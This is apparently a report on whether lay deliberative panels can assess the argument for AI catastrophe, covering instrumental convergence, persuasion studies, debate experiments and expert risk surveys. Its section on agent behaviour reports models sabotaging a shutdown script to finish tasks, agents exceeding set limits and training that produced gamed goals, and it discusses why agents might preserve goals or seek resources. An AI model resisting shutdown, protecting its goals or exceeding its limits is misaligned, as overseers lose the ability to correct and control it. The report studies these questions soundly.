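Tarsney adds that one agent's gain in power is not always another's loss. If everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza another suggested, each has complete power over the order. But he expects one agent's gain to be at least partly another's loss when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. He does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals.

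### Keeping a goal and promoting it

One objection concerns only the claim that agents will protect their goals. The usual argument for that claim is that a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips has a reason to resist being changed into one whose goal is to minimize it, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Someone who gives up her goal of running a marathon is not irrational to stop training for it, because she no longer has that goal.

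On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that developers will probably build AI systems that care about preserving their values anyway. The reader argues that humans are roughly like this and that current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too. If so, a system might protect its goals even though rationality did not require it to.

The timing objection also conflicts with the view of another sceptic, Gallow, who considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He imagines an agent that will be able to choose between A and B if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose A if it changes them. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, while changing them leaves only one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn at random as in the ten-outcome example, the agent keeps its desires two times in three. Even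 an agent that did not care about preserving its goal could resist shutdown and gather resources while it had that goal.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions premise 4. He argues that it depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers two kinds of account that philosophers have proposed, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence. A panel that spent its weekend on this would probably not learn much about AI. Members already have a rough idea of when money or time helps with a project, and the disagreements that would change their vote are about other questions.

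### How AI agents have behaved

Premises 3 and 7 are about what training produces, so the behaviour of real systems is better evidence for them than any theorem.

Researchers have many examples of training that taught a system the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent whose trainers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, kept chopping as fast as it could in new surroundings and destroyed the forest. Both show that a system's goal can differ from the one its makers intended.

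Thorstad replies that such systems are very simple, and that the argument needs far worse mistakes than these. Even a system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would technically have an unintended goal. He expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer and smaller errors. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would consider this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

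That is some evidence that language models understand what people want, but weak evidence about how they would act. A model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it during a long task, and an agent with a bad goal would have a reason to give the same answer.

Tests of what agents do have been less reassuring. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some language models had sabotaged a program that would have shut them down before they finished a simple task. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown made this much rarer in some of them but did not always prevent it. In 2026 AI developers disclosed cases in which agents had exceeded the limits set for them.

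Someone who accepts the argument will see this as the behaviour Omohundro predicted. On this reading, the models avoided shutdown because it would have stopped them finishing, even though nobody told them to value survival. A sceptic can reply that developers train these models heavily to complete tasks, so a model that receives two conflicting instructions may simply follow the wrong one. The sceptic can also point out that disabling a script during a test falls far short of seeking control over humanity.

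Both readings fit the facts reported so far. The tests support premises 4 to 6, because they show that an agent with an ordinary task sometimes resists shutdown to complete it. They provide much less evidence about premise 7. To choose between the two readings, a panel would need to know how often agents resist shutdown, what instructions they were given, and whether newer models resist more or less often. Panel members would have to rely on other people's reports for all of this.

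### Which steps a lay person can judge

The sorting in the table below is this report's own, and no experiment has tested it. To "judge" a premise here means to form a view of it that further teaching would be unlikely to overturn. An hour of teaching would cover the ten cards, Thorstad's bank, Dreamland and the two positions in Tarsney's example, with time for questions.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful of the easy cases, because some members will feel that a truly intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. But the argument requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and they all know of clever people with bad ones.

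Premise 5 is in the middle group because panel members can see within an hour why counting possible goals is a poor way to predict real ones. They can then consider, without any mathematics, the more useful question of whether staying switched on would help AI agents do the jobs people give them.

Premise 3 does not belong there, even though anyone can understand the tomato example. The example shows that training can go wrong, but members would also need to know how often it does in large modern systems, and how often testers notice. Premise 7 is similar. A member can learn in an hour that it does not follow from premise 6, which is worth knowing, but she still won't know whether premise 7 is true.

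| Premise | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build agents more capable than people | Must trust someone | Members can see that companies want to build them, but whether and when they will succeed is a technical forecast |
| 2. A capable agent can have any goal | Can judge at once | Everyone knows of clever people with bad aims |
| 3. Some agents will have unintended goals that tests miss | Must trust someone | Examples show that it can happen, but only specialists know how common it is and how good the tests are |
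| 4. Staying on, keeping the goal and having resources help with most goals | Can judge at once | It is familiar from ordinary projects, and members can think of exceptions such as the milk delivery |
| 5. Real goals are like most possible goals in this respect | Can judge after an hour | The cards show where the nine in ten comes from, and Dreamland shows why it may not apply |
| 6. Agents will usually try to get what helps them | Can judge after an hour | Members have to separate what is useful from what is worth its cost, and see that the answer varies with the situation |
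| 7. Some agents will override people on a scale that takes away their control | Must trust someone | It depends on how much weight training gives to people's wishes, which members cannot observe |
| 8. People will be unable to stop them | Must trust someone | It depends on the abilities of future systems and on safeguards that few outsiders can inspect |

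## Whether lay people can tell strong arguments from weak ones

Suppose a panel member puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, then raises her estimate to 30% after a talk on instrumental convergence. If a bad argument would have moved her just as far, the organisers can't take the increase as evidence that she followed the argument and judged it well, or use her new estimate to gauge the danger.

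Researchers who present people with an argument can measure persuasion, understanding or accuracy. They measure persuasion by asking what people believe before and after, and understanding by quizzing them on the material. Accuracy is harder to measure because researchers need questions whose answers they already know, so that they can count how often people are right.

Testing whether members are fit to judge the arguments themselves requires measuring how accurately they tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Goldman's rule for weighing an expert's opinion also applies to a member's own reaction. If sound arguments convince her 80% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time, finding an argument convincing should double her odds that it is sound. If both kinds convince her 80% of the time, her being convinced is no evidence that an argument is sound, even if she can repeat every step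 from memory. Scott Alexander was in this position with ancient history. Studies that measure only persuasion or understanding can't distinguish between these two cases, and all the studies of AI risk described below are of that kind.

### A poll with a decoy

The closest test of this question is informal. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then each read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the risk again.

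Among the eleven arguments, the pollsters included a decoy, the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. They introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. People who could tell relevant arguments from irrelevant ones should have ranked it last. It received the third-highest rating for being compelling, though only two arguments did worse at raising estimates.

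The decoy's rating is easy to excuse, since participants may have thought it a good argument about music. Its effect on estimates is more worrying, because two real arguments did worse at raising them. But with 500 people divided among eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers. If a fifth of them raised their estimates, that would be nine people per argument, and two or three different answers could change the ranking.

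In the main round, 20% of participants (100 people) raised their estimates, 15% (75 people) lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. If those who changed their answers had moved up or down at random, a gap this large would still appear about one time in fifteen. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points.

Some of the changes in people's estimates clearly had nothing to do with the arguments. People who answered on a slider changed their answers much more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem acceptable. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median 11%, but these figures partly depend on how people had to answer.

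Counterarguments had a larger effect. When the pollsters listed some under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Perhaps the participants weighed both sides and found the critics more convincing, or perhaps they went along with whatever they had read last. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether estimates would rise again, but nobody seems to have tried this. If they did rise, an organiser might be able to steer the verdict by choosing which side participants read last.

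The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, but this may not count against deference. The same reader noticed that the argument gave 5% as an example of the chance experts put on extinction, and more than half of the participants across the whole poll had started higher than that. The poll counted someone who came down from 24% towards 5% as unpersuaded, even though she was deferring to the experts.

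AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking. The poll measured persuasion and asked respondents to report their own understanding. The pollsters noticed that the arguments they considered worst were roughly the ones that raised respondents' estimates least. This is weak evidence that the public can tell good arguments from bad, and it assumes that the pollsters can too.

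### An evening at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a book event that was more like an assembly's learning phase. About 180 people attended the event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better placed to interpret human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

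Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after survey answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. How much people's estimates changed depended heavily on how familiar they said they already were with the subject.

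| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The experts were self-described, and two people made up the 20% who lowered their estimates.

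The pattern in the table fits two explanations equally well. Newcomers may have responded sensibly to good arguments that were new to them but that the experts had already taken into account. Or they may have failed to see the flaws in a practised speaker's case.

The four groups began with similar estimates, but afterwards the less familiar groups tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar ones. The evening moved newcomers away from the truth if the experts are the better judges, though it may have moved them closer if the experts are too reluctant to change their minds. Greater familiarity does not always go with less worry, however. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned.

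Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with genuine updating of beliefs, but people misled by a clever speaker would probably feel surer too. It is uncomfortable that the people who knew least gained the most confidence after only an hour on such a difficult subject.

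The audience was unusual because everyone had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. An assembly picked by lot would contain far more people who had never considered the matter or who thought it ridiculous.

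The survey also had no control group, such as a second audience surveyed before and after a talk on something else, so Kestin and Soares couldn't measure how much answers change just because people fill in the same form twice. Some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares, though the survey was anonymous. The survey asked about familiarity only at the end, so people surprised by the talk may have remembered knowing less than they did.

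Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin, who questioned him, was the study's other author. They disclose this and most of the other limits, and nothing suggests that they misreported the answers. But an organiser would want someone with no stake in the result to repeat the survey, ideally with a sceptic giving the opening talk. If newcomers then lowered their estimates just as readily, they would be following the speaker. The Harvard survey measured persuasion and confidence but did not test understanding.

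### From articles to randomised experiments

Alexia Georgiadis ran earlier tests of this kind for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger. The results were published in 2023. After 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

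A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven news items on 350 Americans, and the average estimate rose after every item. An essay by Yudkowsky in *Time* had the largest effect, at 11 points. Items from outlets that most participants trusted usually led more people to name AI as a possible cause of extinction. Readers may have taken the source into account, but the items also made different arguments. To separate the two effects, a study would have to show people the same article under the names of two different outlets.

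The first study counted the material as effective if it raised readers' estimates. A reader who studied the article carefully, found a flaw and kept her old estimate therefore counted as unaffected. This measure is reasonable for a publicity campaign, but it cannot show whether people judged the arguments well.

Fewer people are also new to the idea now. At the end of 2022, about 7% of the participants named AI among three likely causes of human extinction before seeing any material, and by April 2023 about 12% did. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, from 2026, suggests that many members of a new American panel would already have heard of the idea. If the Harvard pattern holds, they would change their minds less than people did three years ago.

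Later researchers have used much larger samples and random assignment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms.

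That is reassuring for organisers who fear that a session on extinction would draw attention away from everything else. But a headline is too short to contain a chain of reasoning. If a headline alone can make people more worried about catastrophe, their becoming more worried after a full argument does not show that they assessed it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people something closer to an assembly's reading pack. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' perceptions of it, and found little immediate effect. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave 100 of their participants a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. They excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension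 questions correctly, which left 97.

These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing. But the result was inconclusive for the question closest to AI catastrophe, which was whether humans might lose control of AI.

So people can pass a test on what they have read without clearly changing their minds about the central warning. Perhaps they understood the articles and doubted them, which would be encouraging. But the researchers asked different questions about losing control of AI before and after the reading, and 97 people may have been too few to detect a modest change. This is one of the few studies on AI that checked understanding, though nine questions on three articles mostly test whether people paid attention.

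Campaigners have found it hard to persuade people about AI catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, and leaving catastrophe until last. Both studies were looking for persuasive messages, and how persuasive a message is has little to do with whether it is true. A sound argument about extinction may fail to persuade people because extinction is hard to imagine.

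Making a remote danger easier to imagine can change people's opinions without giving them any new argument. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. In an experiment with 894 people about cyberattacks on satellites, those who wrote stories became substantially more supportive of protecting satellites than those who read an expert-written account. In a similar experiment on science funding, the effect was much smaller and occurred almost entirely among people who knew little about the subject.

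At Harvard too, newcomers changed their views the most. The writers had mainly imagined how a problem would feel, so a large shift among newcomers can depend more on how real a danger seems than on how good the arguments are. If organisers open a weekend with a vivid scenario, some of the shift in opinion will probably come from the scenario.

### When people attend to the argument

Psychologists have studied for decades what makes people respond to arguments and what makes them rely on the speaker. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman ran the classic experiment in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They told American undergraduates that their university was considering an exam that final-year students would have to pass to graduate, then played them a recorded case for it.

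The researchers varied three things:

1. *The stakes.* Some students heard that the exam might start the next year, so that they would have to sit it. Others heard that it would start in ten years.
2. *The arguments.* Some heard arguments based on statistics and other data, and others heard weak ones that relied on anecdotes and personal opinion.
3. *The source.* Some heard that the report came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and others that it came from a class at a local high school.

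Students who would have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left long before it started responded more to who had written the report.

This supports teaching the arguments. Assembly members have volunteered several weekends and know that people will read their recommendations, so they should be more like the students who faced the exam. Organisers may also help by explaining how a decision on AI would affect members' own lives, though that could also frighten them.

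The researchers in the 1981 experiment chose their arguments by trying them out on other students, and the "strong" ones were those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts. They had not shown that any of the arguments were correct. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, criticises the whole tradition for defining the quality of an argument by how audiences perceive it. The experiment therefore showed only that motivated people respond to features that students find convincing, and a skilled advocate can give those features to a false argument.

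The subject was also easy. Any student has a fair idea of what an exam does, but few people know how often safety tests miss an AI system's unintended goals. Petty and Cacioppo later theorized that people need both the motivation and the ability to assess an argument. Without the ability, even people who care a great deal may have to go by the speaker's manner or qualifications.

*Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), by Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel, describes an experiment in which mock jurors watched a trial about whether a chemical at work had caused a man's illness. When the plaintiff's expert used difficult technical language, jurors found him more convincing if he had better credentials. His credentials made no such difference when he gave the same kind of evidence in plain language. Deliberators who are taught the arguments about AI catastrophe could therefore start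 deferring to experts once they can no longer follow those arguments.

Kim directly compared the two styles of briefing, though on climate change rather than AI. She wanted an approach that might work better than consensus messaging with people who distrust experts. Some of her 1,435 participants read an article about the effects of climate change on Miami that explained in detail how scientists had reached their conclusions. Others read a version that relied mainly on the scientists' authority. The detailed explanation made people more willing to accept the message, apparently because they felt less pushed, but it did not make them more supportive of the policy.

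This suggests that giving reasons does not make a briefing less persuasive, and may make it more so. But more acceptance was a good outcome in Kim's experiment because scientists already know that the climate is changing. Nobody knows whether detailed reasons would have increased acceptance of a false claim just as much.

### When the science seems easy

Lay readers of simplified science tend to trust their own judgement more and to feel less need of experts. Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues call this the easiness effect. An argument-based briefing may have the same effect, since its writer will try to make it clear.

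In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues gave lay people real health articles, some written for the general public and others for experts. People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgments of them. In an earlier experiment, *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), the researchers wrote the texts themselves to make the same claim easier or harder to read, and found a similar effect.

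The readers had learned very little medicine in those few minutes. Popular articles leave out the disputes and qualifications that would show readers how much they are missing. Readers find each sentence easy to follow and conclude that they can settle the question.

These experiments measured agreement and confidence, so they do not show that people judged badly. If the popular articles were accurate, readers who agreed with them were right. But readers might have felt just as sure about an equally clear article that was wrong.

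The newcomers at Harvard had just heard a clear, short talk from an experienced speaker, and their confidence rose more than anyone else's. The easiness effect would explain this, although Kestin and Soares did not vary the talk's difficulty.

The ten playing cards carry the same risk. A member who has dealt them may feel she has checked the mathematics of AI catastrophe, when she has checked only one simplified example. Dreamland would help her more because it makes her less sure of something she had just understood.

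Organisers can also tell members what the simple version leaves out. In *You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), Scharrer, Marc Stadtler and Bromme found that alerting readers to how complex and controversial a subject was weakened the effect. A briefing on AI might state, after each step of the argument, which specialists dispute it and what a member would need to study to follow the dispute.

### What people learn in a deliberative poll

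An assembly gives its members far more than a short article to read. The nearest well-studied model is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin designed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and question competing experts. At the end they take the survey again.

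*Considered Opinions* (2002), by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell, describes the first national deliberative poll, in which about 300 people met in Manchester for a weekend in 1994 to discuss crime. They answered more factual questions correctly afterward than before, and many changed their views. For instance, they became less inclined to think that sending more people to prison would reduce crime. Later deliberative polls on other subjects have usually found that people learn.

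This is good evidence that ordinary people can and will study a policy question. It makes Allen's faith in educating jurors look more reasonable, at least for subjects such as crime. But the quiz tests whether people have learned facts, often ones given in the briefing. Someone could know how many people are in prison and still be unable to tell whether an argument about deterrence is any good.

The changes of opinion are evidence that people were persuaded, but prison policy has no agreed right answers against which to check whether their judgement improved. Supporters point out that much of the change often comes from the people who learned most. This could be because knowledge improved their judgement, or because they absorbed more of the organisers' material, including any slant in it.

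The gap between learning facts and judging arguments is probably wider for AI. A member could learn that developers train systems by rewarding good results and that some agents have resisted shutdown in tests, and answer questions about both correctly. She would still have to decide how much we can infer from a test with a shutdown script about a system that does not yet exist.

### Judges who can be right or wrong

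AI researchers have measured how often human judges pick the right answer after hearing two sides argue over a question with a known answer. They want to know whether people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by listening to two of them argue.

A typical experiment works like this:

1. Researchers take a long story and a difficult multiple-choice question about it.
2. Two debaters read the story. One argues for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one.
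3. The judge has not read the story. She sees only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters choose to show her.
4. She picks an answer, and the researchers check it.

The judge is in much the same position as a panel member. She has to decide between two people who know more than she does, and one of them is arguing for something false.

The first results were poor. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each side did not make judges more accurate when they could also look briefly at the story themselves. Adding a round of replies did not help either.

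Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used experienced human debaters and allowed several rounds of exchange. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they could question only one expert, who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without hearing a debate.

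The table converts these scores into the ratio from Goldman's rule. The conversion assumes that there are two possible answers and that judges are equally accurate whichever one is correct.

| What the judge heard | Right answers | How much her verdict should multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Khan) | 60% | 1.5 |
| One expert, right half the time (Michael) | 74% | 2.8 |
| Two human debaters (Michael) | 84% | 5.3 |
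| Two AI debaters (Khan) | 88% | 7.3 |

A verdict that multiplies the odds by five is useful. By this standard, Brewer was too pessimistic about what people can learn from hearing both sides of a dispute they could not have settled alone.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistakes after a debate, the honest debater had made an error that a better debater might have avoided. In 52% of the mistakes after hearing a single expert, the expert had obscured the evidence, and a more skilful expert would presumably do so more often. These results suggest that relying on a confident lone speaker is risky, and that choosing a capable opponent matters as much as choosing the main speaker.

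Still, a panel on AI would have a harder task. The judges in these experiments knew that the answer was in the story and that the quotations were genuine, and a single quotation could sometimes settle the matter. No document contains the answer to whether AI systems will override people, and a debater who says that safety tests usually work cannot prove it with a quotation. Both debaters might also be sincere but badly informed. Michael and colleagues used judges who had practised, and most assembly members will not have.

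Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a more publicly controversial subject in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with one. The debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate overall, but people with mainstream views gained about 15 points and sceptics only about 5. So debate gave less help to people whose first opinion was wrong, who are the panel members most likely to need it.

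An experiment in which people heard only one side had a less comforting result. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with the AI model GPT-4o, which was told to argue either for the theory or against it. A version without the usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. A fluent case seems to have swayed these people about as much whether it supported the conspiracy theory or opposed it, as Alexander feared.

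Together with the debate experiments, this suggests that people judge arguments much better when a competent opponent is present. It may also explain why a few counterarguments made such a difference in the AI Impacts poll. But a list of objections differs from a debate in that nobody answers the objections.

A large panel would not remove the remaining errors, because its members would all hear the same speakers. If 100 members each had an 84% chance of being right and made their mistakes independently, the majority would almost certainly be right, but one misleading claim that nobody challenged could fool most of them at once. Similarly, ten experts who copied one another may provide no more evidence than one.

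Nobody can yet run such a test on AI catastrophe itself, because nobody knows the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because health researchers had already settled the claims about COVID-19. An organiser could, however, test members on smaller questions about AI that specialists in both camps would answer the same way. Two such questions, both with the answer no, are whether Turner's theorem alone shows that real AI systems will seek power, and whether an agent with random desires that makes a single choice is more likely to stay on than to shut down.

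A pilot group could hear two speakers argue each question, with one defending the wrong answer as persuasively as possible, and then vote. If most of the group chose the wrong answer, the organisers would know before the assembly met that their teaching had not worked. A good score would be a reason to trust members with premises 5 and 6 of the argument, which they can judge after an hour. It would be a much weaker reason to trust them with premise 7, because no speaker could demonstrate in the room how a trained system weighs people's wishes.

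## Whether there are experts on AI catastrophe to defer to

A member who can't observe how a trained system weighs people's wishes could ask a researcher who trains such systems. But that researcher may know little about the rest of the argument. Premise 8 is that people will be unable to stop the system, and specialists in computer security or biological weapons probably know more about that. Philosophers have examined how the premises fit together, and forecasters have practice in turning mixed evidence into a probability. Heads of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't. Anderson advised citizens to rank experts by how close they are to the subject, but AI catastrophe involves several subjects, and an expert close to one may not be close to the others.

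Organisers could ask each expert only about the part of the question she knows. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks only in areas where they had expertise. All of them then picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most for the years up to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 27% of the experts, and 22% picked dangerous capabilities in AI systems. This method gives a panel better-informed answers on each part, but somebody without expertise in combining those answers still has to turn them into an estimate for catastrophe, because nobody has that expertise.

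### What each group estimates

AI Impacts, which ran the poll with the decoy about music, is better known for surveying AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues answered. About half of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and about a tenth of those contacted replied to the survey.

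*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 experts on various dangers and 89 "superforecasters", people whose earlier predictions about world events had been unusually accurate, made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then studied the disagreement over AI more closely. In spring 2023 it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The eleven "concerned" participants were all domain experts. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

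| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (SMARTmania) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
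| Concerned experts, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |

An organiser who trusted only superforecasters would tell the panel that the danger is well below 1%, while one who trusted the concerned specialists would say it is 20%. The figures in the last two rows are very close to the invented 0.1% and 20% that made a 1% limit useless in the earlier example.

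A briefing on what philosophers and company heads believe would mostly have to quote individuals. The philosopher Carlsmith first put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10%. Thorstad, also a philosopher, finds the argument unconvincing. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a much vaguer outcome than extinction.

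Researchers at AI companies differ even more. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher and not the philosopher who wrote about experts, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. You couldn't average these answers, because they address different questions.

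Organisers could also reasonably consult experts outside AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of national security professionals, supported by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to lead the world in AI. That answer combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. The proposal to split the question leaves that judgement to citizens.

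### How far to trust a survey

In 2023 the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A briefing could truthfully report either, but the spread is more informative. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

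Individual researchers may not have firm views either. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some of them a narrower question, about the chance of extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. A consistent person could not give both answers, since losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction. Grace and colleagues found an even stranger gap in the researchers' timelines. The researchers expected machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the chance that every occupation would be automated to reach 50% until 2116. Because the answers are so sensitive to wording, the rise from 5% to 10% between the two rounds doesn't prove that researchers became more worried.

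Researchers are also less preoccupied with extinction than a survey about extinction suggests. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open-ended survey whose organisers sorted thousands of replies by hand. Most of the worries were more immediate and social than extinction. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone who thinks first of misinformation may still give extinction a 5% chance when asked. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports similarly mixed views in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. More than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, but 38% thought the main danger of the next ten years was people misusing AI.

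Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to how AI Impacts framed the questions in its 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underrated the method because they misunderstood it. Both could be right, since a carefully run survey can still ask people for an estimate they don't have.

The numbers also change as people repeat them. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told viewers that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep developing it. But the question researchers answered also covered futures in which people survive without power, and it didn't specify that development continues. Professionals make such mistakes too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel what share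 of the panel's members would say by 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader objected.

An organiser might try to avoid these problems by asking AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the AI Impacts question, but warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls. By Goldman's reasoning about copied opinions, they add almost nothing to the survey.

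### Eight weeks of talking

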